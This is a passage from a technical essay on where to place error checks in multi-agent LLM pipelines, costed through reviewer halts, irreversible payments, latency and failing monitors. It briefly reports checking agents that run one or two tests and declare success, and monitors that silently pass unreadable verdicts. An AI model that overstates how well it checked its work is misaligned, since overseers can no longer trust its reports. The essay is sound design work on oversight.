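The judge's lead is probably overstated, because the results reflect what each control could have detected, and a real model judge often misses problems visible in its input. Contracts, source requirements and checks of the real state are more attractive because code can enforce much of them with little compute. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often these controls would have stopped a good run.

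Detecting an error was not enough to stop it. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents retried, replanned or otherwise responded in 34, but no response fully removed the wrong material. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false assumption.

Singh and Pawar compared placements directly. With one check after the last agent, 58.4% of their planted errors survived, almost as many as with no checks and far more than with a check at every handover. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their final check could neither correct nor withhold a report, so it could hardly reduce the number of surviving errors. The final check in the ten-thousand-document example does much better because it halts the documents it rejects.

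In their results for the separate handovers, the two later checks added only 1.5 percentage points to the share of errors caught by the check after the Researcher. This is a strong case for checking extracted figures immediately, but the test favoured the first check because every planted error started with the Researcher. An early check can't catch a mistake that the Analyst or Writer makes afterwards.

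### A rule for placing a check

Whether a check is worth adding at a given point depends on the following quantities:

- e is the share of documents that are wrong at that point.
- m and f are the check's miss rate and false alarm rate.
- q is the share of the errors it catches that nothing later would stop in time.
- S is the cost of a silent error, and H the cost of a halt.
- W is the later work that stopping a wrong document saves.
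- c is the cost of running the check on one document.

The check catches an error in a share e(1 − m) of documents. If nothing later would have stopped the error, the halt replaces a cost of S with a cost of H. If a later check would have stopped it, someone would have had to handle a halt anyway, so the early check saves only the work in between. Against this, the owner pays for running the check and for its false alarms. The check is worth adding if:

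e(1 − m) · [q(S − H) + W] > c + (1 − e) · f · H

S includes only harm that a halt can still prevent. Once an irreversible action has happened, its harm no longer counts toward S, so the check has to run before the action. If the action is reversible, a check afterwards can still prevent most of the harm.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a similar rule for choosing between two checks on a stage's input. The more expensive check is worthwhile only if its extra cost is at most λ(1 − g)μΔρ, where λ is the penalty for an error, g is the chance that the stage adds an error of its own, μ is the chance that its input is wrong, and Δρ is the extra share of wrong inputs that the more expensive check catches. The factor 1 − g is included because catching a wrong input doesn't help if the stage then adds its own error.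 The rule leaves out false alarms and the cost of halts, so following it would lead to too many checks in a pipeline where people have to deal with what the checks stop.

### A report that can be corrected and a payment that can't

Suppose the pipeline writes internal reports, and anyone who finds a mistake can correct the page. Assume that a silent error costs $20 on average, a halt costs $5 for ten minutes of a reviewer's time, and a model call costs $0.10.

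The pipeline already has a final check with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The owner is considering adding a check with the same rates after the retrieval stage, where 2% of documents are wrong. If the two checks miss errors independently, q is 0.2. Stopping a document after retrieval saves $0.50 because it skips four more stages and the final check. The expected benefit per document is 0.02 × 0.8 × (0.2 × 15 + 0.50), or about 5.6 cents. Running the new check and handling its false alarms costs about 14.9 cents per document, so it isn't worth adding.

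Now suppose the documents are invoices, the last stage sends an irreversible payment, and a wrong payment costs $2,000 on average. The benefit of the same early check rises to about $6.39 per document, while its cost stays at 14.9 cents. With the other prices unchanged, the early check is worthwhile once a silent error costs more than about $49.

Even when errors do little harm, an early check can be worthwhile because it prevents wasted work. If a run cost $10 and stopping early saved $6.70, in line with the median gap between error and failure that Wang and colleagues found, the check on the internal reports would save about 15.5 cents per document on average, just enough to cover its cost.

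A check written in ordinary code is easier to justify. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), which tested whether agents preserved requirements when handing over work, code checks took microseconds. If a code check costs almost nothing to run and stops 0.1% of correct documents, its main cost is false alarms, at about half a cent per document. Even if it caught only a fifth of the errors after retrieval, it would save about 1.4 cents per internal report.

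*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that verify citations, similarly found that language model checks cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based ones. One rule-based tool performed comparably to the model checks without calling a model. An owner can therefore afford rule-based checks at every handover and keep model checks for the few places where the formula supports them.

The next table uses these prices to compare whole arrangements, adding up the cost of model calls, halts and silent errors for all ten thousand documents. It assumes that the final check runs on the finished payment order before code releases it.

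| Safeguard | Internal reports | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24,200 | $1,927,000 |
| One final check | $14,100 | $394,000 |
| A check at every stage | $19,800 | $392,000 |
| Stage checks and a final check | $19,000 | $94,000 |
| Two compared, independent errors | $19,400 | $55,000 |
| Two compared, half shared | $24,200 | $967,000 |
| Three voting, independent errors | $16,200 | $133,000 |
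| Three voting, half shared | $25,100 | $1,025,000 |

For the internal reports, the single final check is the cheapest. A three-way vote with half of the errors shared would cost slightly more than no safeguard.

For the payments, comparing two replicas is the cheapest option if their errors are independent, but one of the most expensive if they share half of them. An owner who hasn't measured the overlap would do better to combine stage checks with a final check. This assumes that the final check catches 80% of what the stage checks miss. If both kinds of check missed the same errors, the cost would return to about $394,000.

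The position of the final check matters even more. If it ran before the last stage instead of on the finished payment order, the extra silent errors would cost $292,000. That would pay for a lot of work on holding payments until they pass the check.

### Delay and reviewers' time

Suppose each model call takes ten seconds. The pipeline then takes 50 seconds per document, 60 with a final check, or 100 with a check at every stage. A vote among three replicas adds little delay if the replicas run at the same time, but the pipeline takes 150 seconds if they run one after another. Many systems may not run them in parallel. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) found that on a large production platform, only 0.225% of pairs of requests on parallel branches overlapped in time.

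Waiting for a person usually takes much longer. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed a day's records of almost 179,000 sessions across three deployed applications. The sessions were idle for far longer than they were working, and the idle time included users thinking or deciding whether to approve something.

At ten minutes each, the 859 halts from the final check would take about 143 hours to review, and the 1,811 halts from comparing independent replicas about 302 hours. Reviewers with only 100 hours can handle 600 halts. Beyond that, a halt effectively costs more than $5, because each false alarm takes up time needed to review a real error. *HALLMARK* reaches a compatible conclusion, that model-based citation checks are useful mainly where errors are common or where people filter out the false alarms afterwards.

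Automatic retries are much cheaper. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected cost of retrying each of n steps until a perfect check accepts it as n(1 + v)/(1 − ε), where v is the cost of a check relative to a model call and ε is the chance that an attempt is wrong. With five steps, a 2% error rate and checks that cost as much as a model call, the expected cost is 10.2 calls, compared with 10 if no attempt were wrong.

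The formula assumes that attempts are independent. In the example, one retry after the final check would leave the reviewers about 12 hours of work if all the documents were equally hard, but slightly more than 100 hours if the same documents failed every time.

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that when agents keep exchanging views, correction that is too strong for its delay can stop those views from settling. The paper's experiments with language models don't establish whether real agents behave this way. A one-way pipeline doesn't have this feedback loop unless it sends work back for revision.

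### Safeguards that fail

A safeguard is another component that can break. Anthropic warns that each added agent is a possible point of failure with its own prompts to maintain, and that checking agents often run one or two tests and declare success. Kim and colleagues found that coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in the more complicated hybrid ones. The faults Wu describes went unnoticed longest when they were in the settings and schedules between components, and every new safeguard adds more of these.

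The voter needs the same testing as the agents it combines, including tests with one of them unavailable. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend this after a missing replica caused their only wrong vote. A model used as a checker also needs a rule for answers that the surrounding program can't read. *Signed but Not Safe* counted an unreadable verdict as no objection, to reflect how a monitor that returned nothing would behave. A pipeline that has to fail loudly should halt when a verdict is missing.

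A check can also share a fault with the work it examines, as when an agent and its tests both depend on a broken tool. Anand and Singh simulated a cheap check that sometimes lost most of its ability to catch errors in this way. Switching to other checks when a warning signal suggested trouble lowered the share of wrong outputs from 18.3% to 13.7% for the same spending. Switching did not help when the signal carried no information. The simulation used assumed rates and no language models.

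Spreading checks across stages limits the damage when a check breaks. If the single final check in the example stopped working, silent errors would rise from 192 to 961. If the check after retrieval broke in the version with five stage checks, they would rise from 188 to about 350. In both cases the only immediate sign would be fewer halts, so the pipeline should raise an alarm when its halt rate drops unexpectedly, as well as when it rises.
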